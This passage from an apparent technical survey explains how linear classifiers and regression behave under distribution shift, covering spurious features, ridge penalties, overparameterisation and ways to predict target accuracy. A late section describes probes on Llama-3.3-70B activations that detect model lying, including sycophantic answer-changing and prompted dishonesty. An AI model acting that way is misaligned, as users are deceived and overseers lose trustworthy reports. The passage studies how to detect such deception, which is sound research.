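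Principal component regression, which fits least squares to only the k leading components, achieves the 1/n rate here. It gives the minor directions zero weight rather than reduced weight, so their variance on the target matters only through errors in the estimated subspace. These errors are small if the major variances are well above the minor ones and the total source variance is not much larger than the largest eigenvalue. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) derives the lowest worst-case error that any estimator can reach in high-dimensional regression under covariate shift, and shows that a variant of stochastic gradient descent comes close to it for a wide range of shifts.

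The advantage of principal component regression depends on the true rule having little weight in the minor directions. If the rule does have weight there, the loss from dropping those directions is greatest when the target data vary most along them.

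## Features that predict the label only on the source

In the covariate shifts considered so far, the correct rule was the same on source and target, and most of the extra error came from estimating it with limited data. A classifier can also fail because it has learned a relationship between features and label that holds on the source but not on the target.

A spurious feature predicts the label on the source, but this relationship disappears or reverses on the target. A core feature predicts the label the same way on both. Suppose most of the attack prompts in a probe's training set came from one online forum, and most of the harmless prompts came from elsewhere. Any activation that reflects the forum's writing style then helps classify the training prompts, but it may be useless on prompts from other users.

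### Why source data cannot expose a spurious feature

Noise can also put weight on features that don't predict the label on the target. But these weights come from chance correlations in one training set that a fresh sample from the source won't contain, so they lower accuracy on held-out examples. They also shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the training set size n grows.

A spurious feature correlates with the label throughout the source distribution. Held-out source examples share this correlation, so a classifier that uses the feature usually does better on them. When the feature adds information that the core features lack, more source data only makes the estimate of its weight more precise.

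*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmission with 88% accuracy at the hospital where it was trained and 62% at a partner hospital. The model relies on the day of the week, because the first hospital's triage policy concentrated severe cases on weekends. That correlation is stable at the first hospital, so standard evaluation would not catch the problem.

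One method for detecting spurious features requires data from at least three environments, such as different hospitals. It replaces each feature's values with values from a reference environment and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change differs in size between environments, the method classifies the feature as spurious. This assumes that the average values of spurious features differ between environments and that the distribution of core features doesn't. For a linear model, the result doesn't depend on the feature's weight, so the method detects whether a feature's distribution shifts, not how much the classifier relies on it. It would also miss a feature whose link with the label reverses while its overall distribution stays the same.

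### A core feature and a stronger spurious one

Suppose the classes are equally common and the classifier has two features, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within each class. The class means differ by 2 on the core feature and by 4 on the spurious one. The Fisher direction is then proportional to (1, 2), so the spurious feature gets twice the weight of the core one.

The source SNR is (2 + 2×4)/√(1 + 4) = 4.47, which gives an AUROC of 0.999. If the spurious class difference disappears on the target, the gap between the mean scores falls from 10 to 2, but the standard deviation stays at √5. The AUROC drops to 0.74, below the 0.92 from using the core feature alone. If the spurious difference reverses to −4, the gap becomes −6 and the AUROC is 0.03.

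The table shows the AUROC for several spurious weights, with the core weight fixed at 1.

| Spurious weight | Source | Spurious link vanishes | Spurious link reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.897 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.841 | 0.159 |
| 2 (Fisher direction) | 0.999 | 0.736 | 0.029 |

Halving the Fisher weight from 2 to 1 lowers AUROC on the source by only 0.0006, but raises it by 0.10 if the feature's link to the label vanishes. Source data are therefore almost no help in choosing how far to reduce the weight. Setting it to zero lowers AUROC a lot on the source, where the feature is informative.

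When the spurious feature is no longer linked to the label on the target, it acts as noise. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a general form of this result for squared error that also covers non-linear predictors. The target error equals the error of the predictor averaged over the spurious feature, plus the variance that the spurious feature causes in the original predictor's output. This requires that, on the target, the spurious feature carry no information about the label once the core features are known.

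In the terms of the first section, this example is a concept shift, because the same feature values give different label probabilities on the source and the target. With class means at ±1 on the core feature and ±2 on the spurious one, the log-odds of the positive label are 2x₁ + 4x₂ on the source, but 2x₁ on a target where the spurious feature is no longer linked to the label. Even with unlimited source data, a classifier would learn exactly the source rule, which is wrong on the target.

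### Which predictor a ridge penalty favours

The Fisher direction depends only on how well each feature separates the classes relative to its own variance, so changing a feature's units makes no difference. With a ridge penalty, units matter, because the penalty multiplies the weight on an uncorrelated feature of variance s² by s²/(s² + λ/n). When λ/n = 0.1, a feature of variance 1 keeps about 91% of its weight, and a feature of variance 0.01 keeps about 9%.

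Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature predict the label equally well on the source, each with an SNR of 2, but one has a within-class variance of 1 and the other 0.01. The table gives the AUROC when the class means and covariance are known exactly.

| Penalty and variances | Source | Spurious link vanishes | Spurious link reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.500 |
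| λ/n = 0.1, spurious feature varies more | 0.939 | 0.556 | 0.103 |
| λ/n = 0.1, core feature varies more | 0.939 | 0.920 | 0.897 |

The penalty makes the classifier rely almost entirely on whichever feature varies more. This protects against the shift if that feature is the core one, but makes the effect of the shift much worse if it is the spurious one. The source AUROC is 0.939 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Penalties reduce the weight that noise puts on low-variance directions, but they are not a general defence against spurious features.

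Gradient descent also favours spurious features. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters that share a spurious attribute. The network fits the component along each eigenvector of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, and the large clusters produce the large eigenvalues. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, for example, the network has fitted only about 4.5% of the second component when it has fitted 99% of the first.

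Longer training reduces the difference in speed, but doesn't remove the preference. When the cluster means are perpendicular, the final weight along the mean of a cluster that makes up a fraction π of the data is

π|μ| / (σ² + π|μ|²)

where |μ| is the length of the cluster mean and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With |μ| = 1 and σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82, and a cluster with 5% gets 0.33. If σ² were zero, both weights would be 1. The variance within clusters thus plays the same part as a ridge penalty. Lim and colleagues also trained larger networks on image datasets with known spurious attributes. The spurious attributes predicted the label less well than the core ones, but they aligned better with the directions that the networks learn first.

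### Reliance that comes from the penalty

In the two-feature example, the spurious feature added information about the label that the core feature lacked. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study the case where the spurious features add none. The label is a linear function of the core features plus noise, and the spurious features correlate with the label only because they correlate with the core features.

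Because the correct rule gives the spurious features zero weight, breaking the correlation between core and spurious features is a pure covariate shift. Least squares with more examples than features also gives them zero weight on average. A ridge penalty changes this. Take one core and one spurious feature, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5. The correct weights are (1, 0), which is an equal mixture of the sum direction (1, 1) and the difference direction (1, −1). The variance is 1.5 along the sum and 0.5 along the difference. An effective penalty of 0.5 keeps 75% of the weight along the sum but only 50% along the difference, so the weights become

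½ × 0.75 × (1, 1) + ½ × 0.50 × (1, −1) = (0.625, 0.125)

The spurious feature now has a positive weight, even though it has no direct relation to the label.

To measure this reliance, Bombari and Mondelli replace the core features of an example with those of an unrelated example, keep its spurious features, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. In high dimensions, this covariance C is close to

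C = βᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻¹P Σβ

Here β is the true weight vector, Σ is the covariance of all the inputs, and P keeps the spurious features and sets the core ones to zero. The effective penalty κ is larger than λ/n because estimating many weights from few examples adds to the shrinkage. It is the positive solution of

κ − (κ/n) tr(Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹) = λ/n

C is zero when there is no penalty and n is greater than p. It also approaches zero as the penalty becomes very large, because every weight shrinks. For penalties in between, C depends on the covariance, and tends to be larger when the spurious features have a few directions of very high variance and when the core features almost determine the spurious ones. In photographs of boats and trucks, equalising the variances of the background pixels reduced the model's reliance on the background.

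The table shows the results of this formula for 400 pairs of core and spurious features, each like the pair in the example above, with 2,000 training examples, |β| = 1 and label noise of variance 1. The errors exclude the unavoidable label noise. Bombari and Mondelli give formulas for the source error and C. The target errors use the same approximation with the target covariance.

| λ/n | Reliance C | Source error | Target error, correlation 0 | Target error, correlation −0.5 |
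|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 0.06 | 0.026 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.063 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.067 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 2.7 | 0.048 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

As the penalty λ increases up to λ/n = 0.4, the source error falls while the reliance on spurious features rises. Bombari and Mondelli prove that such a range exists when there are enough examples per feature and the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance. Reliance is then still rising at the penalty with the lowest source error, so choosing the penalty by held-out source error selects a model with some spurious reliance. In their simulations on Gaussian data and on coloured handwritten digits, the range included λ/n of about 0.1.

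But more reliance doesn't always mean more error on the target. In the table, λ/n = 0.4 is also the best penalty on both targets, because it reduces the error from noise by more than it adds in systematic error. Without a penalty, the weights are right on average but noisy, especially along the difference directions, where the source has little variance and the target has more. Similarly, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that in very wide random-feature models, the best penalty is the same for every covariate shift when the true rule is spread evenly over all directions.

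The penalty becomes harmful if one keeps λ/n fixed while collecting more data. With unlimited data and λ/n = 0.4, the error is 0.08 on the source and 0.16 on the target with the reversed correlation. Without a penalty, it would be zero on both.

### When more source data makes the target error worse

If the link between features and label changes, more source data can increase the target error, even with the regularisation penalty that is best for the source. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) derive the exact error of ridge regression when the input distribution stays the same but the true weights change from β on the source to β* on the target.

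The extremes are easy to compare when the features are uncorrelated with variance 1. With no data, ridge regression predicts zero for every input, which gives a target error of |β*|². With unlimited data it learns β exactly, which gives |β − β*|². Their model also gives a short formula for everything in between. If the penalty is the best one for the source, it shrinks the learned weights by an average fraction s, which falls from 1 with no data to 0 with unlimited data, and

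target error = |β − β*|² + s(2β·β* − |β|²)

The sign of the bracket determines whether more data help. Suppose |β| = 1, features holding a share q of its squared length keep their link to the label on the target, and the other features lose theirs. The target error is then 1 − q + s(2q − 1), where s falls from 1 with no data to 0 with unlimited data. For q = 0.75, the error falls from 0.75 to 0.25 as data increase, and for q = 0.25, it rises from 0.25 to 0.75. At every sample size, more data therefore reduce the target error if q is above one half and increase it if q is below one half.

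When features have unequal variances, more data can help at some sample sizes and hurt at others. Nguyen and colleagues give half the features one tenth of the variance of the rest and split the signal equally between the two groups. Ridge regression needs few examples to learn the high-variance features but many to learn the low-variance ones. If the spurious features have high variance, adding data hurts when the training set is small. If they have low variance, it hurts when the training set is already fairly large, because by then the model is mostly learning those features.

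They also trained logistic classifiers on 10,000 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing. They then shuffled the low-variance principal components between test images, which removed those components' relation to the label. When only a few high-variance components kept that relation, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate. The theory covers squared error, so this result is evidence that the effect also occurs in classification.

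### Why extra parameters can cancel reweighting

The best-known evidence that larger models rely more on spurious features comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), who used two image tasks in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In one, the label was the type of bird, and most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. In the other, the label was hair colour, which correlated with gender. They grouped the images by label and spurious attribute and recorded the error in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. To help the rare groups, they reweighted the training examples so that every group counted equally.

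In hair-colour classification, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The largest networks fitted every training example and had lower average error, but their worst-group errors were above 60%. In bird classification, the worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 random features, and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training example.

A small linear example reproduces this pattern. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature equals y plus noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature equals y in 90% of the examples and −y in the rest. Reweighting the groups to count equally removes the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, so least squares on these two features uses only the core feature and has an error of 16% in every group.

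Adding a very large number of pure noise features, with total variance small compared with n, lets the model fit every training label exactly. Many weight vectors then have zero training loss however one weights the examples, so the shortest of them can't depend on the reweighting. As with the minor directions in the previous section, the noise features act as a ridge penalty, which is negligible here. The weights on the core and spurious features are therefore those of an unweighted fit, 0.26 and 0.59 respectively.

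| Features and training method | Majority error | Minority error | Source average | Error if the link vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, reweighted | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Two features, unweighted | 0.06% | 89% | 9% | 44% |
| Many noise features, reweighted or not | 0.06% | 89% | 9% | 44% |
| Many noise features, majority reduced to balance the groups | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

In this example, extra parameters do harm by cancelling the effect of reweighting, but they don't make the model worse than an unweighted fit. Discarding majority examples still works because it changes which data the model has to fit. Sagawa and colleagues also found that this worked for classifying hair colour, where a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

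One explanation is that the choice between features depends on how many examples the model has to memorise, meaning fit using noise features that affect no other example. Each memorised example adds about the same amount to the squared length of the weights. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, whereas one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all examples. Logistic regression on separable data converges to the direction of the shortest weight vector that classifies every example with a fixed margin, so it favours the spurious feature when the minority is small enough.

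They prove that a sufficiently overparameterised classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a reweighted classifier without noise features has a worst-group error of less than a quarter. The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, but their simulations showed the same pattern at nine to one. Overparameterisation no longer increased worst-group error when they balanced the groups or removed the spurious signal.

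An unpenalised probe with more than half as many features as training examples can usually fit its training set perfectly, so reweighting rare groups has little effect if training runs to convergence. A ridge penalty or early stopping leaves some training loss, so reweighting can affect the result.

### Spurious weight when the core features are sufficient

The memorisation argument above assumes a noisy core feature. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two reasons why linear classifiers use spurious features even when the core features can classify every example correctly.

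The first is the geometry of the training set. In their image data, separating more examples with a fixed margin takes a longer weight vector, probably because larger sets include more difficult examples. Let A be the length needed to separate all examples using core features alone, and M the length needed for the minority examples. If M is much smaller than A, a classifier can save length by using the spurious feature for the majority and the core features for the minority. For a spurious feature with values ±1, they prove that the maximum-margin classifier gives it a weight between

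1 − 2√(M/A) and A/M − 1

When M/A is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the feature then reduces a majority example's margin by at least 1.6, so examples whose margin was 1 are misclassified.

The second cause is stopping gradient descent after a finite time. Suppose the core feature equals the label and the spurious feature matches the label with probability above one half. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, but the first steps of gradient descent follow each feature's average correlation with the label, so they give the spurious feature a positive weight. As the classifier fits the examples, the gradients shrink, and later steps remove this weight slowly. The ratio of the spurious to the core part of the score falls as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million would only halve it.

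To isolate this second cause, they copied the majority examples in a balanced image dataset until these outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying examples doesn't change the maximum-margin classifier, but the networks trained on the copied data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

### What later work found about model size

Larger models do not generally rely more on spurious features. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language models of many sizes without reweighting. Increasing the size never clearly raised the worst-group error. It reduced the error of pretrained models on the bird task and a language task, but made little difference to models trained from scratch. In the small example above, extra parameters likewise did no harm to an unweighted fit. The gains in pretrained models may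 come from better features, since larger pretrained models differ from smaller ones in more than parameter count.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact error of ridge regression with random projections when the training data mix two groups with different covariances, label noise or true weights. In this setting, the gap between the groups' errors can persist however many parameters the model has. Training one model on both groups can produce a larger gap than training a separate model on each, even when the groups are equally large and there is no spurious correlation.

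Later work found causes of spurious reliance other than the preference for a large margin. Lim and colleagues show that classifiers can still prefer high-variance features when the training method limits the margin. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a related effect of the training loss. Once a classifier has fitted the majority of examples with a spurious feature, those examples contribute little gradient, so training pushes it less towards learning the core feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the label depends on a non-linear combination of inputs, and a linear spurious feature correlates with the label. The network learns the spurious feature first, and then fails to learn the true rule from a number of examples that would be enough without that feature.

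### Why extra parameters help under covariate shift

Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that larger random-feature models are more robust to covariate shift. This does not contradict the results above, because extra parameters do different things in the two settings. In the covariate-shift analysis, the labelling rule is fixed and spread evenly over the input directions, and no training examples are reweighted. Extra random features help there by averaging out the randomness of the hidden layer.

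Averaging over random hidden layers does not remove a bias they all share. A very wide random-feature model behaves like linear ridge regression, and Bombari and Mondelli prove that its effective penalty stays positive even when the explicit penalty λ is zero. As width grows, the model's reliance on spurious features therefore levels off at that of the ridge model. The size of the effective penalty depends on the non-linear function. In their simulations with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, an unpenalised model with a strongly non-linear function relied on the spurious features, while one with a nearly linear function hardly did.

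Extra parameters are harmful when they let a model fit minority examples that a smaller model could fit only by using the core feature. In the reweighted example, the minority points kept the spurious weight at zero until the noise features let the model memorise them. Giving a linear probe more activations can have the same effect if the new activations are mostly noise, but can help if they make the core feature easier to read.

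## Predicting performance on a new distribution

Source performance is easy to measure, but target labels are often scarce or missing, so it would help to know when a classifier that does better on the source also does better on the target, and by how much. On many real shifts, source and target accuracy are closely related. In the spurious-feature example in the previous section, however, a larger spurious weight raised the source AUROC and lowered the target AUROC.

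### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, on held-out source data and on a shifted target. It transformed both accuracies with the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ⁻¹, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. When target accuracy was plotted against source accuracy on this scale, the models lay close to a straight line for many shifts. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for.

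| Source and target | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs; a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet photographs; a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs; the same with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013; from 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs; from new cameras (pretrained models) | 0.881 | 66 |
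| Wildlife photographs; from new cameras (models trained from scratch) | 0.536 | 63 |

In the CIFAR-10 reproduction, changing the regularisation penalty, the training time or the size of the training set changed a model's accuracy on both the original and new test sets, but the model stayed on the line relating the two. Older theory does not predict this, because it only bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between the distributions, and the bound allows almost any pattern when that distance is large.

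One exception was the task of finding tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the source data had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

Even a perfect linear relationship between source and target accuracy only describes how different classifiers compare under one shift. Estimating its slope and intercept requires knowing the target accuracy of at least a few classifiers. High source accuracy alone is not enough to predict how much accuracy a classifier will lose under a new shift.

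### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues explain the line with two equally common Gaussian classes, with means ±μ and variance σ² in every direction. The shift changes the means to ±(aμ + bΔ), where Δ is a direction of length 1, and changes the standard deviation to cσ. A linear classifier w with its threshold at zero has source accuracy Φ(w·μ/(σ|w|)). Putting the target mean and standard deviation into the same expression gives

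Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (a/c) Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (b/cσ)(w·Δ/|w|)

The first term is a line with slope a/c, the same for every classifier. The last term depends on w through the cosine of the angle between w and Δ. If Δ is a random direction chosen independently of w, this cosine is typically about 1/√p, so the term is close to zero when there are many features. Their theorem bounds the deviation from the line by (b/cσ)√(2 ln(2/ε)/p), with probability at least 1 − ε.

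Suppose a/c = 0.7, b/cσ = 1 and p = 8,192. A classifier with 95% source accuracy should have a target accuracy of 87.5%, and a typical Δ changes this by about a quarter of a percentage point. But the target accuracy is 98% if Δ points along w and 56% if it points the opposite way.

The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on the premise that the shift is independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can violate this premise deliberately, but ordinary shifts can violate it too. When a spurious feature loses its link to the label, the class means move along a direction that classifiers trained on the source have learned to use. Pretraining can also violate the premise, helpfully, if the pretraining data contain information about the shift. Models pretrained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training fell on a different line, with a smaller loss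 on the target. A probe's features come from a network pretrained on a very wide range of text, so there is no particular reason to assume independence for probes.

### Shifts that favour some directions

The Gaussian model also assumes equal variance in all directions. If the within-class covariance is Σ on the source and a multiple of Σ on the target, the SNR of every classifier shrinks by the same factor and the line survives. Adding independent noise of variance v to every feature has a different effect. The variance of the score becomes

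wᵀΣw + v|w|²

Two classifiers with the same SNR on the source can have very different |w|², because a large weight on a low-variance direction adds a lot to |w|² but little to wᵀΣw. In the two-feature example from the first section, where feature 2 has a variance of 0.01, the classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) are both 84% accurate on the source. Adding noise of variance 1 to each feature reduces their accuracy to 76% and 72% respectively. If the noise has the same covariance as the source data, both fall to 76%.

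Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 with equal noise on every pixel and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images. They also note that in the Gaussian model, a ridge penalty improves robustness to equal noise in all directions. This is consistent with the earlier results on low-variance directions, and implies that penalised classifiers should lie above any line fitted to unpenalised ones.

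### Monotonic relations under subspace shift

Source error is enough for choosing between classifiers if lower source error always means lower target error, even when the relationship isn't linear. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, look for conditions that guarantee this monotonic relationship when source and target inputs occupy different subspaces of the feature space.

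Their simplest case is ridge regression with unlimited source data. The inputs have variance 1 in every direction of their subspace and none outside it. Let P be the projection onto the source subspace and Q the projection onto the target subspace. Ridge regression learns fPβ, where the fraction f falls from 1 to 0 as the penalty grows. It can't learn P⊥β, the part of β outside the source subspace. Leaving out label noise, the errors are

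source error = (1 − f)²|Pβ|²

target error = (1 − f)²|QPβ|² + 2(1 − f)(QPβ)·(QP⊥β) + |QP⊥β|²

Without the middle term, the target error would be a linear function of the source error as the penalty varies. The middle term vanishes if one subspace contains the other, or if β lies in the source subspace. It also averages to zero when β is random, with all directions equally likely. If the middle term is negative, the relation is not monotonic, because the source error keeps falling as the penalty shrinks to zero, but the target error rises once the penalty drops below some value.

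In a check on real data, object-detection networks' squared errors in predicting object positions on one photograph collection were approximately linearly related to their squared errors on another. In one of the networks, 100 of the 512 principal components carried about 96% of the variance on each collection, and the two 100-dimensional subspaces had an overlap of 0.855, where 1 means identical. So the subspaces roughly satisfied the containment condition.

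### Why classification is more forgiving than regression

Their main theorem covers finite training sets in the proportional limit. It assumes that the source inputs have equal variance within their subspace, that the source and target covariances share eigenvectors, and that β is random. The weights learned within the source subspace are then f times the true weights plus independent noise, whatever the (convex) loss, ridge penalty, label noise or number of examples. Scale the true weights to have variance 1, and let h² be the variance of the noise in each weight. Three numbers describe the shift:

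- g_n is the average target variance over the directions of the source subspace;
- g_s is the same average, weighted by the squared true weights;
- m is the target variance of the true score, divided by the part that comes from the source subspace, so it is at least 1.

For regression, up to a common factor, the errors are

source error = (1 − f)² + h²

target error = g_s(1 − f)² + g_n h² + g_s(m − 1)

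Excess shrinkage and noise contribute equally to source error, but they do so for target error only if g_s = g_n, meaning that the target variances are unrelated to the sizes of the true weights. Otherwise, two models with the same source error can have different target errors, so there is no monotonic relation between the two errors.

In classification, multiplying all the weights by a constant changes nothing, so the error depends on f and h only through h/f. Let θ be π times the error rate when the correct label is the sign of the true score. Then tan θ = h/f on the source, and

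1/cos²θ_target = m [ 1 + (g_n/g_s) tan²θ_source ]

The target error always increases with the source error, even when g_s and g_n differ. For example, if m = 1 and g_n is four times g_s, a classifier with a source error of 11% has a target error of 20%. If instead one eighth of the true score's target variance comes from directions that the source lacks, m is 8/7, and even a classifier with no source error misclassifies 11.5% of target examples.

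LeJeune and colleagues also show by simulation that the relation can fail for the logistic and hinge losses, which depend on the overall size of the weights as well as the error rate. Validation accuracy is therefore a better guide than validation loss when tuning a classifier for a shifted target. If the ridge penalty is replaced with certain other penalties, such as one on the absolute size of the weights, the relation is monotonic only when g_s = g_n.

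Equal source variances are a strong assumption for probes. When the variances differ, a ridge penalty removes noise mainly from low-variance directions, which also changes how the noise is distributed. No single g_n therefore describes all penalties, and in general the classifiers don't share one curve. In a test on real data, the researchers trained several networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits and applied them to a harder collection. Each type of network followed its own curve during training. The formula fitted most of them well, with m and g_n/g_s adjusted for each network, but it failed for one.

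### The exact line for random features

For random-feature regression without a ridge penalty, the relation is an exact line as long as the number of random features, N, exceeds the number of training examples, n. Eliminating N from the earlier error formula, A + B/(N/n − 1), gives

target error = A_target + (B_target/B_source)(source error − A_source)

The slope is B_target/B_source. If B is twice as large on the target, then whenever adding random features reduces source error, it reduces target error by twice as much. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, when source and target have the same total variance, the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. Existing results for ImageNet models agree with this. The slope was above 1 for greyscale images and below 1 for images that human annotators labelled consistently.

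The linear relation between source and target error does not extend to models with fewer random features (N) than examples (n). When N is above n, adding features only averages out the randomness of the hidden layer. When N is below n, it also changes the average prediction, by different amounts in directions of high and low variance. Source and target weight those directions differently, so the relation between their errors becomes strongly non-linear. A small ridge penalty leaves the relation approximately linear.

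This result is narrower than the classification result above, because only N varies along the line. Changing the number of training examples would also change A and B.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

All these relations need some information about the target distribution, part of which can come from unlabelled examples. Two classifiers agree on an example if they give it the same label, so measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct label. On many shifts where accuracies follow a line, the rates of agreement between pairs of independently trained networks follow the same line, a pattern called agreement-on-the-line.

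To predict target accuracy, one trains several classifiers, measures how often each pair agrees on source and target examples, and fits a line to the transformed rates. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of source examples and 80% of target examples, and another pair on 95% and 87%. The line through these points predicts 84% target accuracy for a classifier with 93% source accuracy.

*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) shows that the pattern appears even in linear classifiers on Gaussian classes, so it doesn't require deep networks. The paper treats a classifier partway through gradient descent as a mixture of its random starting weights and the best possible classifier. Within this model, it proves a lower bound on how far agreement departs from a line. The bound grows in proportion to accuracy's departure from a line, so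 agreement can't follow a line closely when accuracy is far from linear. This gives a partial check on the method, and the check needs no target labels.

Agreement between classifiers doesn't reveal any error they share. For example, as random-feature models trained on the same examples with different random hidden layers get wider, their predictions all converge to those of one ridge model, so their disagreement goes to zero on both distributions. Their errors approach A_source and A_target instead, which generally puts the two lines at different heights.

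Agreement between probes is a worse guide to accuracy under concept shift. If the labels change but the distribution of inputs doesn't, the probes agree as often on the target as on the source, so the estimate shows no loss of accuracy, however large the real loss is. Probes that all rely on the same spurious feature will keep agreeing when that feature stops predicting the label.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

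How often two linear classifiers agree on the target depends on how strongly their scores are correlated there. For two weight vectors w and w_T, this correlation is

MCS = wᵀΣ_tot w_T / √( (wᵀΣ_tot w)(w_Tᵀ Σ_tot w_T) )

where Σ_tot is the covariance of all the target examples, with both classes pooled. This is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS). The ordinary cosine has the same form with the identity matrix in place of Σ_tot, so it counts every direction equally, including those along which the target hardly varies.

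Even in the simplest case, that of the two difference-of-means classifiers described earlier, the ordinary cosine is only 0.5 but the MCS is 0.83, because the classes differ along the direction the classifiers share.

Let w be a probe trained on the source, and let w_T be the Fisher direction of the target, Σ⁻¹δ, with δ and Σ now the target's class difference and within-class covariance. Write s for the SNR of w on the target and z for the SNR of w_T, which is the highest possible. Ying and colleagues express the MCS in terms of these two numbers. Scale w so that wᵀΣw = 1, which makes w·δ = s. With equally common classes, Σ_tot = Σ + ¼δδᵀ, and the three parts of the formula become

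wᵀΣ_tot w_T = s(1 + z²/4)

wᵀΣ_tot w = 1 + s²/4

w_Tᵀ Σ_tot w_T = z²(1 + z²/4)

Dividing the first by the square root of the product of the others gives

MCS = (s/z) √( (1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4) )

When z is large, this tends to s/√(4 + s²). For Gaussian scores, the AUROC of w on the target is Φ(s/√2). Both are S-shaped functions of s with similar curvature, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line.

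| SNR on the target, s | AUROC | MCS, very large z | MCS, z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | – |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.89 | – |

For large z, the slope near the centre is 1/√π ≈ 0.56 for every task. The relation flattens only at the top, where the AUROC is close to 1.

### Results on language-model probes

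In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to separate true statements from false ones, or honest answers from lies. Five of their datasets covered different kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In a sixth, the model changed its original answer to match one the user had stated (sycophantic lying). In a seventh, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected. The other three datasets were existing honesty tests.

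Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for the five kinds of truth also transferred well to one another, but scored only about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds of lying. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance. Source performance was nearly the same for all the probes, so it did not predict which transfers would fail. This doesn't contradict accuracy-on-the-line, which compares many classifiers under a single shift, because each pair of datasets here is a different shift.

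The MCS between the source probe and a probe trained on the target explained the variation in AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The activations have 8,192 dimensions, but their effective dimension on these data was below 100, so most of the directions included in the ordinary cosine have little effect on any probe's scores.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, so they shared a common direction despite the poor transfer between them. A probe trained on one dataset apparently learns a mixture of a general truth direction and directions that work only on that dataset. Transfer also depended on how the model itself was trained. Probes for the kinds of truth other than ethical had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat-tuned version.

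The later paper, which derives the formula, repeats the comparison on three models, four layers of the largest, and 24 datasets that also cover gender classification and standard language tasks. Ying and colleagues split each target dataset in half, fitted the reference probe and the covariance on one half, and measured the source probe's AUROC on the other. R² was at least 0.93 in all eight conditions, whereas for the ordinary cosine it ranged from 0.72 on gender classification to 0.06 on the language tasks. The result depends on the correlations between features. When the covariance matrix kept only the variances, R² on the language tasks was 0.002.

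### Where the linear relation fails

The formula also gives four conditions under which AUROC stops being a linear function of MCS.

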